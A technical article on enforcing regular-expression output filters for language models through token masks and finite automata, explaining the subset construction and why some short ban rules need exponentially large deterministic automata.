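# Deterministic automata for language-model output filters and the exponential cost of compiling them

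## Output filters, finite automata and token masks

An output filter for a language model is a rule about what the model may write, together with the program that enforces it. Developers use these filters to make a model return valid JSON, a text format that other programs can parse, or to keep booking numbers and banned phrases out of its replies. Many of these rules can be written as regular expressions, the pattern notation behind most text-search tools. Every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads characters. A developer can build the deterministic version of that machine in full before the model writes anything, which makes enforcement very fast. But for some patterns that fit on half a line, the deterministic machine has more states than any computer could store.

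### Blocking tokens before the draw

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings of bytes, often words or pieces of words. The fixed list of a model's tokens is its vocabulary. Vocabularies usually hold between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, according to the documentation of LLGuidance, a Microsoft Research library that enforces output rules, and each possible byte is itself a token. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text generated so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special stop token or the output reaches a length limit.

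A filter can act just before the draw. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ after the text so far, and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the sampler draws from

$$p_c(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \ \text{ for } v \in A, \qquad p_c(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

which is, in slightly different notation, the formula in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026). The list that records the set $A$, with one yes-or-no entry per vocabulary token, is the token mask. OpenAI brought the technique into wide use in August 2024 with its Structured Outputs feature, and by May 2025 it had moved that feature to LLGuidance.

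A cruder method without a mask is to draw a token, check it against the rule, and draw again if it fails. In the worst case this loop runs once for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model cannot start its next step until the loop ends. A mask avoids this wait because the CPU can compute it while the GPU is still running the model. According to LLGuidance's documentation, the time available to compute the mask is 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token, depending on the speed of the model, the number of CPU cores and how many requests the server is handling at once.

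Prompting and fine-tuning change how likely a token is, whereas masking removes it, so the guarantee covers everything the decoder can emit. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that masking does not guarantee that the output ends or is correct. Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the legal outputs. Suppose a rule permits only `ac` and `bc`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time; it would then write `c` 10% of the time after `a` and 90% of the time after `b`. Both first letters are legal, so the mask leaves the first draw alone and then forces `c`, and `bc` comes out 40% of the time. If the model ran freely and someone kept only the legal outputs, `bc` would make up 0.36 out of 0.42, or about 86%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two distributions differ in general, and *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) cites several studies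 in which hard masking made models worse at some tasks, although the rule still holds.

### What a rule demands and where it acts

A format rule describes the whole output. For example, the regular expression `[0-9]+` requires the reply to consist of one or more digits. A ban rule lists patterns that must not appear anywhere in the output and allows everything else. A simple test case bans an `x` followed by exactly *k* characters and then a `y`. With *k* = 1, it forbids `xay`, `xxy` and `x7y` but permits `xy` and `xaay`. This rule has little practical use, but it is small enough to work through by hand, and the number of states in its deterministic automaton grows exponentially with *k*.

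Either sort of rule can be applied at two points. A masking filter applies a token mask before each token is drawn. For ban rules, the server software vLLM has a setting called `bad_words`, which converts each banned word into a sequence of tokens and blocks the last token whenever the output already contains all the others. A release filter checks generated text before the user sees it. In Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service, for example, a customer can supply a regular expression for a booking ID, and the service then blocks any response that contains a match or blanks out the match. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, each pattern is limited to 500 characters and cannot use lookaround, a construct that tests neighbouring text without including it in the match.

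When a model streams text to the user, a release filter has to hold some of it back. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service by default buffers each chunk until the scan finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so some forbidden text may reach the user before the block takes effect.

A masking filter must check every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation at every step, whereas a release filter checks only one text. A method fast enough to scan a finished reply can therefore be far too slow to compute masks.

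### Regular expressions and finite automata

For token masks, the alphabet $\Sigma$ is usually the 256 possible bytes. A language, in the technical sense, is any set of finite strings over $\Sigma$. Regular expressions describe some of these sets, and Harvey Mudd College's *Regular Languages and Regular Expressions* gives the standard definition. The basic expressions are $\emptyset$ (no strings), $\varepsilon$ (only the empty string) and each single symbol $a$. If $R$ and $S$ are regular expressions, then so are $RS$ (a string from $R$ followed by one from $S$), $R|S$ (a string from either) and $R^*$ (any number of strings from $R$ in a row, including none). Other notation is shorthand, such as $R^+$ for $RR^*$, `[0-9]` for the ten digits joined by `|`, and a dot for any one character. Many programming tools add features that this definition and the theory don't cover, such as backreferences,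 which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F \subseteq Q$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The transition function extends to strings one symbol at a time, with $\delta(q, \varepsilon) = q$ and $\delta(q, wa) = \delta(\delta(q, w), a)$. The automaton accepts $w$ if $\delta(q_0, w)$ is in $F$.

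*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example pattern `(foo)+d`, which matches `food`, `foofood`, `foofoofood` and so on. Its DFA starts in state 0. From 0, `f` leads to state 1, from 1, `o` leads to 2, and from 2, another `o` leads to 3. From 3, `f` leads back to 1 and `d` leads to 4, the only accepting state. In every state, any other letter leads to a dead state, which the machine cannot leave. On `foofood` the machine passes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and accepts. On `foofo` it ends in 2 and rejects.

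In a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), the transition function gives a set of next states, $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to 2^Q$, which may be empty or have several members. Some versions also allow moves that consume no symbol. An NFA accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. The simplest way to run an NFA is to track the set of all states it could be in.

The `x`…`y` rule with *k* = 1 has a natural NFA with four states. State 0 loops on every character, and on `x` it also leads to 1. From 1 any character leads to 2, and from 2 only `y` leads on, to 3. State 3 means that the text contains a forbidden match, and it loops on everything. On the string `xxay` the sets are:

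- at the start, {0};
- after `x`, {0, 1};
- after `xx`, {0, 1, 2}, because the first `x` has now had its one character and the second `x` has opened a new attempt;
- after `xxa`, {0, 2}, because the first attempt needed a `y` here and failed;
- after `xxay`, {0, 3}.

The second `x` completed a match, so the filter must block that last `y`. For general *k* the NFA needs only *k* + 3 states. NFAs and DFAs recognise the same languages, the ones that regular expressions can describe. A standard construction turns any NFA into an equivalent DFA, but the DFA sometimes has exponentially more states.

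A masking filter must also judge unfinished text. `foofo` does not match `(foo)+d`, but the filter must allow it because adding `od` would complete a match. The filter therefore needs to test whether the text is a viable prefix. *GRID* (2026), a system for generating database queries, defines a string $w$ as a viable prefix of a language $L$ if some string $w'$, possibly empty, makes $ww'$ a member of $L$. In a DFA, viability depends only on the current state, since $w$ is viable exactly when some accepting state is reachable from $\delta(q_0, w)$. One backward search from the accepting states finds all the states that qualify.

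Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, define the exact mask. After text $w$, it allows an ordinary token with bytes $b(v)$ if $w\,b(v)$ is a viable prefix of $L$, and it allows the stop token only if $w$ itself belongs to $L$. The stop token is always allowed under a pure ban rule, because any text without a match is already in $L$, but it is often blocked under a format rule.

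A correct mask of this kind prevents dead ends without ruling out any legal output. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of both properties for one checker, under stated assumptions about the lexer and the parser. A length limit can still cut off a viable prefix before it becomes a complete output. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) generated 90 outputs under tight token limits. Only 3 were valid when the engine had no rule for the limit, but all 90 were valid when it also blocked every token after which no valid ending would fit.

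### One token, several states

The automaton advances one character at a time, while the model generates tokens, which rarely correspond to single characters. In an example from LLGuidance's documentation, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama model splits the 39-byte string `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them, `":"`, closes a field's name, separates it from its value and opens the value.

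Koo and colleagues illustrate the effect on the automaton for `(foo)+d` with a toy vocabulary of five tokens: `f`, `oo`, `foo`, `for` and `food`. The token `food` moves the automaton from state 0 through 1, 2 and 3 to 4. It can also follow an earlier `foo`, where it supplies both the last repetition of `foo` and the final `d`, although they are different parts of the pattern. Running each token's characters from each state gives a new table whose columns are tokens. A dash marks a token that leads to the dead state.

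| State | `f` | `oo` | `foo` | `for` | `food` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 |
| 1 | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | – | 3 | – | 4 |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | – |

State 2 has no row because no sequence of these tokens ends there. Different token sequences can produce the same text, such as `foo` alone or `f` followed by `oo`, and the table handles both. Since the toy vocabulary has no token `d`, every legal output must end with the token `food`. A real vocabulary contains all the single bytes, so any legal string can be written as a sequence of tokens.

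Filters that ignore this mismatch let some banned text through. vLLM tokenizes each banned word twice, with and without a leading space, because a word often has a different token in mid-sentence than at the start of a text. But `bad_words` compares sequences of tokens, so it misses a banned word that the model writes in smaller tokens. A filter that runs the characters of every token through an automaton catches the word however it is split. Under the `x`…`y` rule with *k* = 1, such a filter always blocks a token `xay`, but blocks `ay` only when the text so far ends in `x`, and `y` only when the second-to-last character so far is an `x`.

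### Computing a mask by hand

Checking 200,000 tokens one at a time repeats much work, because thousands of them begin with the same bytes. Engines therefore arrange the vocabulary as a tree, called the token trie. Each edge is a byte, each node represents the string of bytes on the path to it from the root, and tokens with a common prefix share the part of the path that spells it. To compute a mask, the engine walks the trie from the root, starting with the automaton in its current state. It moves the automaton one transition for each edge and restores the earlier state when it backs up. Wherever the automaton cannot continue, the engine skips the whole subtree.

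LLGuidance's documentation gives an example with the rule `[0-9]+` and a vocabulary of twelve tokens: `a`, `ab`, `an`, `and`, `ant`, `1`, `10`, `103`, `108`, `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2`. In the rule's DFA, any digit leads from the start state to an accepting state that loops on digits, and both states reject every other byte. At the start of the output, the walk first tests `a`, which fails and rules out all five tokens that begin with it. The byte `1` succeeds, so the token `1` is allowed. Below it, `0` succeeds, which allows `10`, and below that `3` and `8` succeed, which allows `103` and `108`. Back at `1`, the byte `e` fails, which rules out `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2`. The walk takes six byte tests, whereas checking the twelve tokens separately would have taken twenty.

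| Text so far | `a` `ab` `an` `and` `ant` | `1` `10` `103` `108` | `1e` `1e1` `1e2` | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `10` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two masks differ only in the stop token, because the rule requires at least one digit.

With a full-size vocabulary, the saving depends on the rule. The Qwen3.5 models have a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, and Asadulaev counts 0.59 million nodes in its trie. A rule that allows only digits prunes nearly all of these nodes at the first byte. A ban rule usually prunes almost none, because most tokens are allowed at most steps. LLGuidance processes a node in about 13 processor cycles, so a full walk over a trie of this size would take roughly two and a half milliseconds on a 3 GHz processor.

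### What is in doubt, and what is not

A filter can enforce any regular pattern exactly without a DFA. It can keep the set of states the NFA could be in, run every token in the trie from that set, and read off the mask. For an NFA with *n* states, processing one byte takes at most about *n*² operations, so the work per output token is bounded by *n*² times the size of the trie. With 100 states and Qwen's trie, that is about six billion operations, far too many for ten milliseconds. The bound is loose, since most states in a practical pattern have only one or two successors, but it grows polynomially rather than exponentially. The open questions are therefore how long the user waits before the first token, how long each mask takes, and how much memory the filter uses.

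An exact filter may not exist for a policy that is not a regular pattern. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as a set of forbidden strings and call a guard exact if it blocks all of them and passes everything else. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm correctly determines, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. A regular set of banned phrasings is decidable because a finite automaton can check a text in as many steps as the text has characters. Policies about meaning or effect can be undecidable. No algorithm identifies exactly the false sentences of arithmetic, or the programs that would perform a harmful action when run, and for such policies every guard errs on infinitely many strings. Amer, Kinczel and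 Long note that the theorem sets no lower bound on the average error rate. It also does not apply to a model with a fixed maximum output length, for which an exact guard always exists in principle, even where no general method constructs it. A developer can therefore enforce a regular pattern perfectly, but the pattern may not capture what the developer was worried about.

Ahead-of-time compilation means building the whole DFA, and usually its token masks as well, before generation starts. This makes filtering faster during generation because no trie walk is needed. The small table for `(foo)+d` above is a compiled filter. The current state selects a row, the row is the mask, and the entry under the sampled token is the next state. Koo and colleagues point out that the remaining operations (indexing, slicing and basic arithmetic) are simple enough to run on the same accelerator as the model,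 with minimal delay.

DFAs also let a developer check a filter before anyone relies on it. For guards in general, Amer and colleagues also prove that, for any infinite policy, no algorithm can tell from a guard's code whether the guard blocks everything it should. With DFAs, a developer who revises a ban rule can check whether the new filter still blocks everything the old one blocked by running both DFAs side by side and searching for a reachable pair of states in which the old filter blocks and the new one does not. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two state counts. For NFAs the same question is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. But the developer has to build the DFA first, and an NFA with *n* states can require a DFA with as many as 2ⁿ states.

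## How a nondeterministic automaton is made deterministic, and why it can take exponentially many states

The standard method for turning an NFA into a DFA is the subset construction. Rabin and Scott published it in 1959 in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, which also introduced the nondeterministic automaton. They had done most of the work at IBM Research in the summer of 1957, while looking for a more realistic model of a computer than the Turing machine, whose tape has no fixed limit. They found that deterministic machines needed many states even for fairly simple tasks, while nondeterministic ones were smaller and easier to design. They used the subset construction to prove that both kinds recognise exactly the same languages.

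The idea is to take the sets of states that one tracks when running an NFA by hand and make each set a single state of a new machine. The current set and the next character fully determine the next set, so the new machine is deterministic. If the NFA has states $Q$, start state $q_0$, accepting states $F$ and transition function $\delta$, the DFA starts in $\{q_0\}$, accepts in every set that contains at least one member of $F$, and moves by

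$$\delta'(S, a) = \bigcup_{q \in S} \delta(q, a).$$

If the NFA has moves that consume no symbol, the program removes them first, which is cheap.

The two machines accept the same texts. If the NFA has an accepting path for some text, each state on that path belongs to the set that the DFA has reached at the same point, so the DFA's last set contains an accepting state. Conversely, if the DFA's last set contains an accepting state, some state in the previous set leads to it, some state in the set before that leads to that one, and so on back to the start. In forward order, these states form an accepting path for the NFA.

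A program doesn't have to list every subset of $Q$, only those that some text can reach. Baburin and Cotterell (2026), in *Towards A Parametrized Complexity of Determinization*, give pseudocode that amounts to the following:

1. Record the start set $\{q_0\}$ as a DFA state and put it on a list of sets to process.
2. Take a set $S$ off the list. For every symbol $a$, compute $\delta'(S, a)$ and record the transition.
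3. If step 2 produced a set that is not yet a DFA state, record it as one and put it on the list.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty, then mark as accepting every recorded set that contains an accepting state of the NFA.

The procedure always stops because $Q$ has finitely many subsets. The order in which it processes the list doesn't affect which sets it finds. If it finds $D$ sets for an NFA with $n$ states, the number of steps is at most proportional to $|\Sigma| \cdot D \cdot n^2$. For a filter over bytes, $|\Sigma|$ is 256 and $n$ is usually modest, so the running time depends mostly on $D$.

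### The ban rule with two characters in the gap

With *k* = 2, the `x`…`y` rule forbids `xaby` and permits `xay`. Its NFA has five states, one more in the chain than the NFA for *k* = 1. Any character leads from state 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. From state 3, only `y` leads further, to state 4, which means the text has broken the rule. Only three kinds of character matter: `x`, `y` and all others, which `a` can represent.

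The construction starts with {0}. From there, `x` leads to {0, 1}, and any other character leads back to {0}. From {0, 1}, `x` leads to {0, 1, 2} and any other character leads to {0, 2}. These two sets lead to four more: {0, 1, 2, 3}, {0, 2, 3}, {0, 1, 3} and {0, 3}. The total number of sets thus grows from one to two to four to eight, and after that every transition leads either to a set already found or to a set containing 4.

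The table's second column shows, for each set, the last three characters read, oldest first, with a dot for any character other than `x`. When fewer than three characters have been read, the missing ones count as dots.

| Set | Last three | Next on `x` | Next on `y` | Next on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | `...` | {0, 1} | {0} | {0} |
| {0, 1} | `..x` | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | {0, 2} |
| {0, 2} | `.x.` | {0, 1, 3} | {0, 3} | {0, 3} |
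| {0, 1, 2} | `.xx` | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 2, 3} | {0, 2, 3} |
| {0, 3} | `x..` | {0, 1} | broken | {0} |
| {0, 1, 3} | `x.x` | {0, 1, 2} | broken | {0, 2} |
| {0, 2, 3} | `xx.` | {0, 1, 3} | broken | {0, 3} |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | `xxx` | {0, 1, 2, 3} | broken | {0, 2, 3} |

On the text `xaxb`, the DFA passes through {0, 1}, {0, 2}, {0, 1, 3} and {0, 2}. A `y` is legal next and leads to {0, 3}. A second `y` would then be illegal, because exactly two characters would separate it from the second `x`.

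If the program continues after a rule is broken, it finds eight more sets, which are the same eight as before with state 4 added. The other 16 of the NFA's 32 subsets lack state 0, and no text reaches them because state 0 loops on every character. Once state 4 is in the set, it stays there and the text is illegal whatever follows, so a single "rule broken" state can replace these eight new sets. That leaves eight live states and one for broken texts. A masking filter never enters the ninth state because it blocks every token that would lead there.

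### Why the live states double with every extra character

The NFA for general *k* has *k* + 3 states. Every `x` starts a new attempt in state 1, and each later character moves that attempt forward one state. So while the text is legal, state *j* (for *j* from 1 to *k* + 1) is active exactly when the *j*th character from the end is an `x`.

There are $2^{k+1}$ ways to choose which of the last *k* + 1 characters are `x`. Each occurs in some legal text, because a text containing only `x` and `a` has no `y` and cannot break the rule. The subset construction therefore produces exactly $2^{k+1}$ live sets.

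Perhaps a cleverer method could manage with fewer states. To see that none can, take two legal texts *u* and *v* that differ somewhere in their last *k* + 1 characters as to which are `x`. Say that the *j*th character from the end is an `x` in *u* but not in *v*. Now add the same ending to both: *k* + 1 − *j* copies of `a`, and then a `y`. In the first text, the number of characters between that `x` and the final `y` is

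$$(j - 1) + (k + 1 - j) = k,$$

so the text breaks the rule. In the second text, the character at that distance from the `y` is not an `x` (or the text is too short to have one there), so the text stays legal. But a DFA that was in the same state after *u* and after *v* would go through the same states on the shared ending and give the same verdict on both. So it must be in different states after *u* and *v*.

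With *k* = 2, for instance, `axa` and `axx` differ in their last character, so *j* = 1 and the ending is `aay`. Then `axxaay` contains the forbidden `xaay`, but `axaaay` is legal because three characters separate the `x` from the `y`.

Since this works for every pair, any DFA that enforces the rule has at least $2^{k+1}$ live states. It also needs one state for broken texts, which no ending can repair, so the smallest DFA has exactly $2^{k+1} + 1$ states. Each extra character in the gap adds one state to the NFA and doubles the number of live states in the DFA. At *k* = 9, the NFA has 12 states and the DFA has 1,024 live states. At *k* = 19, they have 22 and 1,048,576, and at *k* = 29, they have 32 and more than a billion.

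The proof adapts a well-known one about texts over `a` and `b` that have an `a` exactly *n* letters before the end. Gasarch gives the original proof in *On the Sizes of DFAs, NDFAs, CFGs, CSLs, and TMs* and notes that Meyer and Fischer credited the example to Patterson. The NFA for these texts has *n* + 2 states. Gasarch compares texts of length *n* to show that the DFA needs at least $2^n$ states. Comparing texts of length *n* + 1 in the same way gives the exact number, $2^{n+1}$.

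That language is easy to check from right to left, because the machine can skip *n* letters and check the next one. A masking filter can't read this way, because the model writes from left to right. A release filter that holds a finished reply could read it backwards, but this wouldn't help with the ban rule. Read backwards, the rule forbids `y`, then exactly *k* characters, then `x`, which is the same rule with the two letters swapped.

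### Myhill–Nerode and minimization

The argument from shared endings applies to every regular language. Call two texts *u* and *v* equivalent for a language $L$ if no ending tells them apart:

$$u \equiv_L v \quad \text{if, for every } z \in \Sigma^*, \quad uz \in L \iff vz \in L.$$

This relation sorts all texts into classes, and two texts from different classes can never share a state of a DFA for $L$. So the DFA has at least as many states as there are classes. That many states are also enough, because the classes themselves can serve as states, with the character *a* leading from the class of *u* to the class of *ua*. Any member of the class can be used as *u*, because equivalent texts remain equivalent when the same character is added to both. Rabin and Scott state this result and credit it to Anil Nerode and a closely related one to John Myhill, which is why textbooks call it the Myhill–Nerode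 theorem. It implies that every regular language has a minimal DFA, the one with the fewest states, which is unique up to the names of its states.

Minimization algorithms find the minimal DFA by working out which states of a given DFA are equivalent. A simple method starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. It splits a group whenever some character leads two of its states into different groups, and stops when no group can be split. Each remaining group becomes one state.

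For *k* = 2, the full construction finds 16 sets, which minimization first divides into two groups, the eight live sets and the eight broken ones. No character leads out of the broken group, so it never splits. In the live group, `y` leads to the broken group only from the four sets that contain 3, so the live group splits into two groups of four. Next, an `a` leads to a set containing 3 exactly when the current set contains 2, so each group of four splits into two pairs. In the last round, an `a` separates the sets that contain 1 from those that don't, which splits every pair into single sets. Minimization has merged the eight broken sets into one state and kept the eight live sets as separate states. It cannot merge live states for any *k*, because they all belong to different classes.

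For other automata, minimization can greatly reduce the number of states. Baburin and Cotterell give the extreme case of NFAs with no accepting state. The subset construction may still produce exponentially many sets, which minimization merges into a single rejecting state. But the program must build the large DFA before it can shrink it. Minimization itself takes comparatively little work, about $D \log D$ steps for a DFA with $D$ states over a fixed alphabet.

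Brzozowski's algorithm, from the early 1960s, produces the minimal DFA without a separate merging step. It reverses every transition of the NFA, applies the subset construction, reverses the result and applies the construction again. It can be exponentially faster or exponentially slower than the usual method, depending on the automaton. On the `x`…`y` rule, the number of states grows just as much in the first pass, because the reversed rule is just as hard.

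### The worst case for any automaton

A set with *n* members has $2^n$ subsets, so the subset construction produces at most $2^n$ states from an NFA with *n* states. The ban rule's NFA has *n* = *k* + 3 states, and the minimal DFA for the rule has $2^{n-2} + 1$, about a quarter of the maximum.

For some NFAs, the smallest equivalent deterministic automaton has exactly as many states as the upper bound allows. According to *A Survey on Operational State Complexity* (Gao, Moreira and colleagues, 2015), Oleg Lupanov showed this in 1963 with a family of NFAs over three letters. In 1971 Frank Moore, and separately Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer, found families that need only two letters. Moore's paper, *On the Bounds for State-Set Size in the Proofs of Equivalence* (1971), presents his result as showing that, in certain cases, no equivalent deterministic automaton has fewer states than the subset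 machine in Rabin and Scott's proof.

The Meyer–Fischer NFA has *n* states, numbered 0 to *n* − 1 and arranged in a ring. State 0 is both the start state and the only accepting state. On `b`, every state leads to the next one round the ring. On `a`, each state other than 0 leads both to itself and to 0, while state 0 has no transition. In the subset construction, `b` therefore rotates the whole set by one place, while `a` ensures that 0 is in any set with some other member and turns {0} into the empty set. Rotating and adding 0 can produce every non-empty subset from the start set {0}, and the empty set brings the total to $2^n$. These subsets are all different states of the minimal DFA, because if one contains state *i* and another doesn't, *n* − *i* further `b`s bring *i* round to 0, and only the first set then accepts.

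Growth on this scale requires an alphabet of at least two letters. Gao and colleagues report that with a single letter the worst case is $e^{\Theta(\sqrt{n \ln n})}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$. Output filters use an alphabet of 256 byte values, so this smaller worst case does not apply to them.

The $2^n$ bound and the $2^{k+1} + 1$ states of the ban rule don't depend on any unproven assumption. They come from counting the texts that a DFA has to tell apart, and a faster algorithm for constructing the DFA doesn't change that count. Many other lower bounds in computer science are conditional. *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, surveys results on running times that depend on the assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time.

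The worst case is also a poor guide to the size of any particular filter. Over a three-letter alphabet, for every number from *n* to $2^n$, some minimal NFA with *n* states is equivalent to a minimal DFA with exactly that many states. So knowing the NFA's size only lets a developer place the DFA's size within a very wide range. Whether a rule falls near the top of that range depends on its structure.

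A developer might hope for a quick program that reads an NFA and predicts the size of its DFA, so that the filter compiler could turn down the bad cases before starting. Baburin and Cotterell prove that this is PSPACE-hard, even if the prediction may be off by any fixed polynomial. Their proof starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a given NFA $A$ accepts every text over `a` and `b`. From $A$, which has *n* states, they build an NFA with 2(*n* + 1) states that accepts two kinds of text:

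- any text, then the separator `#`, then a text accepted by Moore's *n*-state automaton;
- a text accepted by $A$, then `#`, then any text.

If $A$ accepts everything, the second kind covers all texts with exactly one `#`. A DFA for those texts needs three states: one before the separator, one after it, and one for texts with a second separator. But if $A$ rejects some text *w*, only the first kind remains possible after *w*`#`. The DFA then has to recognise the language of Moore's automaton, which takes $2^n$ states. A predictor that was right to within a polynomial could distinguish 3 from $2^n$ for all large *n*, and so could decide whether $A$ accepts everything.

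They prove the same for the running time of the subset construction, of Brzozowski's algorithm, and of any method at most a constant factor slower than one of these. Unlike the bound itself, this result depends on a conjecture, because PSPACE-hard problems are certain to be slow only if P and PSPACE are different classes, which nobody has proved. Until someone finds a fast method for such problems, a compiler that accepts arbitrary patterns can determine the size of a DFA only by starting to build it and stopping if it grows too large, though it can still recognise particular shapes of rule in advance.

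### What a filter needs a DFA for

A program can follow a text without a DFA. For the `x`…`y` rule, it can keep the set of active states as *k* + 1 bits, one for each of the last *k* + 1 characters, with a 1 wherever the character was an `x`. For each new character, it shifts the bits by one place, drops the oldest and adds a 1 if the new character is an `x` or a 0 if it isn't. Before accepting a `y`, it checks the oldest bit and blocks the `y` if that bit is 1.

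The pattern `x.{99}y` is seven characters long, but its minimal DFA has $2^{100} + 1$ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The program keeps the same information about the text in 100 bits, which fit in two 64-bit machine words. The DFA is so large because it has a separate state, with its own list of transitions, for every possible value of those 100 bits.

Complementing an automaton means building one that accepts exactly the texts the first one rejects. Ban rules routinely require this, because the developer specifies what is forbidden and the filter has to allow the rest. To complement a DFA, one only has to swap its accepting and rejecting states. Every text leads to exactly one state, so the swap reverses every verdict without changing the number of states.

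The same swap doesn't work on an NFA. In the NFA for *k* = 2, state 4 accepts because the machine recognises forbidden texts. After the swap, states 0 to 3 accept and state 4 rejects. The forbidden text `xaay` leads to the set {0, 4}, and the swapped machine accepts it because an NFA accepts if any active state accepts. State 0 is active after every text, so the swapped machine accepts everything, and a filter built on it would block nothing. To be correct, the swapped machine would have to accept a text only when no path through the original NFA ends in an accepting state, but it accepts whenever at least one path ends in a rejecting state.

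A program that follows one text can avoid this problem by checking the whole set of active states and letting the text pass if none is forbidden. But if a tool needs an automaton for the allowed texts as its input, say to combine it with a format rule, that automaton still has to be built. In the worst case, according to Gao and colleagues, the complement of an *n*-state NFA needs $2^n$ states even as another NFA.

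The ban rule itself is almost as bad. The forbidden texts have an NFA with only *k* + 3 states, but any automaton for the allowed texts, deterministic or not, needs at least $2^{k+1}$. To prove this, we give each of the $2^{k+1}$ texts *u* of length *k* + 1 made of `x` and `a` a partner $\bar u$, formed by replacing each `a` with `y` and each `x` with `a`. With *k* = 1, the partner of `xa` is `ay`, and the partner of `ax` is `ya`. The text $u\bar u$ is always allowed, because the character *k* + 1 places before each `y` is an `a`. An NFA for the allowed texts therefore has an accepting path for $u\bar u$, and that path is in some state after reading *u*. If two different texts *u* and *v* led to the same state, the NFA could switch from one path to the other there, and so accept both $u\bar v$ and $v\bar u$. But *u* and *v* differ somewhere, and at that place one has an `x` where the other's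 partner has a `y`, so at least one of these mixed texts is forbidden. For `xa` and `ax` both are, since `xaya` and `axay` each contain `xay`. The NFA therefore needs a different state for each of the $2^{k+1}$ texts *u*.

For some rules, the same difficulty affects the token mask. Suppose a rule forbids the output as a whole from matching *R* but allows matches within it. The set of active states shows whether the text so far matches *R*, but the mask depends on whether some continuation would give an output that doesn't match *R*. Before the first token, this means deciding whether *R* matches every possible text, the PSPACE-complete problem from the prediction proof. With a DFA for *R*, one backward search from the non-accepting states finds every state from which such a continuation exists. A ban on matches anywhere in the text doesn't have this problem, because a text without a match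 is already a complete legal output.

A DFA also makes it easy to compare two versions of a filter. Rabin and Scott showed that if two DFAs give different results on any text, they do so on one shorter than the product of their state counts. A search can therefore find a text that one filter blocks and the other lets through.

The last task makes ahead-of-time compilation attractive. An engine that gets its mask by reading a single stored row needs one row for each DFA state. Koo and colleagues join the pattern's automaton to a second machine that maps each token to its characters, and they make the combined machine deterministic before the model starts decoding. Because a real vocabulary contains each individual byte as a token, the token version of the DFA can reach every state that the character version reaches. The ban rule therefore needs $2^{k+1}$ live rows.

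An engine could instead store one row for each NFA state, with the blocked tokens listed in advance. Under a ban rule, a token is blocked if it leads from any active state to the broken one, so the engine can merge the active states' rows to find every blocked token. For `x.{99}y`, the table has 101 rows. But the engine then has to read up to 101 rows at each step rather than one, and it still has to run the chosen token's characters through the NFA to find the next set of active states.

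## Which filter rules cause exponential growth

When a rule can match anywhere in a text, several attempts at a match may be in progress at once. If the rule bans `x` followed by exactly *k* characters and then `y`, every `x` starts a new attempt. The size of the DFA depends on how these attempts are related. With a list of banned words, the longest attempt determines all the others, so few combinations can occur. With a gap of *at most* *k* characters, many combinations can occur, but the latest attempt makes the older ones irrelevant, so minimization merges nearly all of the corresponding states. With a gap of exactly *k*, each attempt can succeed or fail independently, so the minimal DFA needs a state for every combination.

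The table counts live states only, without the single extra state for failed texts.

| Rule | Live sets found by the subset construction | Live states in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a list of words, *N* characters in total | at most *N* | at most *N* |
| Permit only listed values, *N* characters in total | at most *N* + 1 | at most *N* + 1 |
| Ban `x`, exactly *k* characters, `y`, at the start of the text only | *k* + 3 | *k* + 3 |
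| Ban `x`, at most *k* characters, `y` | up to $2^{k+1}$ | *k* + 2 |
| Ban `x`, at least *k* characters, `y` | up to $2^{k+1}$ | *k* + 2 |
| Ban `x`, exactly *k* characters, `y` | $2^{k+1}$ | $2^{k+1}$ |
| Require *m* different letters in any order | $2^m$ | $2^m$ |

### Word lists, anchored patterns and fixed key orders

Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published the standard method for word lists in 1975. It arranges the banned words as a tree, like the token trie, and uses the nodes as DFA states. After each character, the current state represents the longest ending of the text that is also the beginning of a banned word.

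Suppose a filter bans `anna` and `nab`. After the text `an`, the machine is in state `an`. The final `n` could also begin `nab`, but the machine doesn't have to record this separately because state `an` already implies that the last character was `n`. If the next character is `a`, the machine moves to state `na`, because no banned word begins with `ana` and `na` is the longest ending of the text that begins one. It blocks `b` in that state. The machine has six live states (the empty string, `a`, `an`, `ann`, `n` and `na`) for seven characters of banned text.

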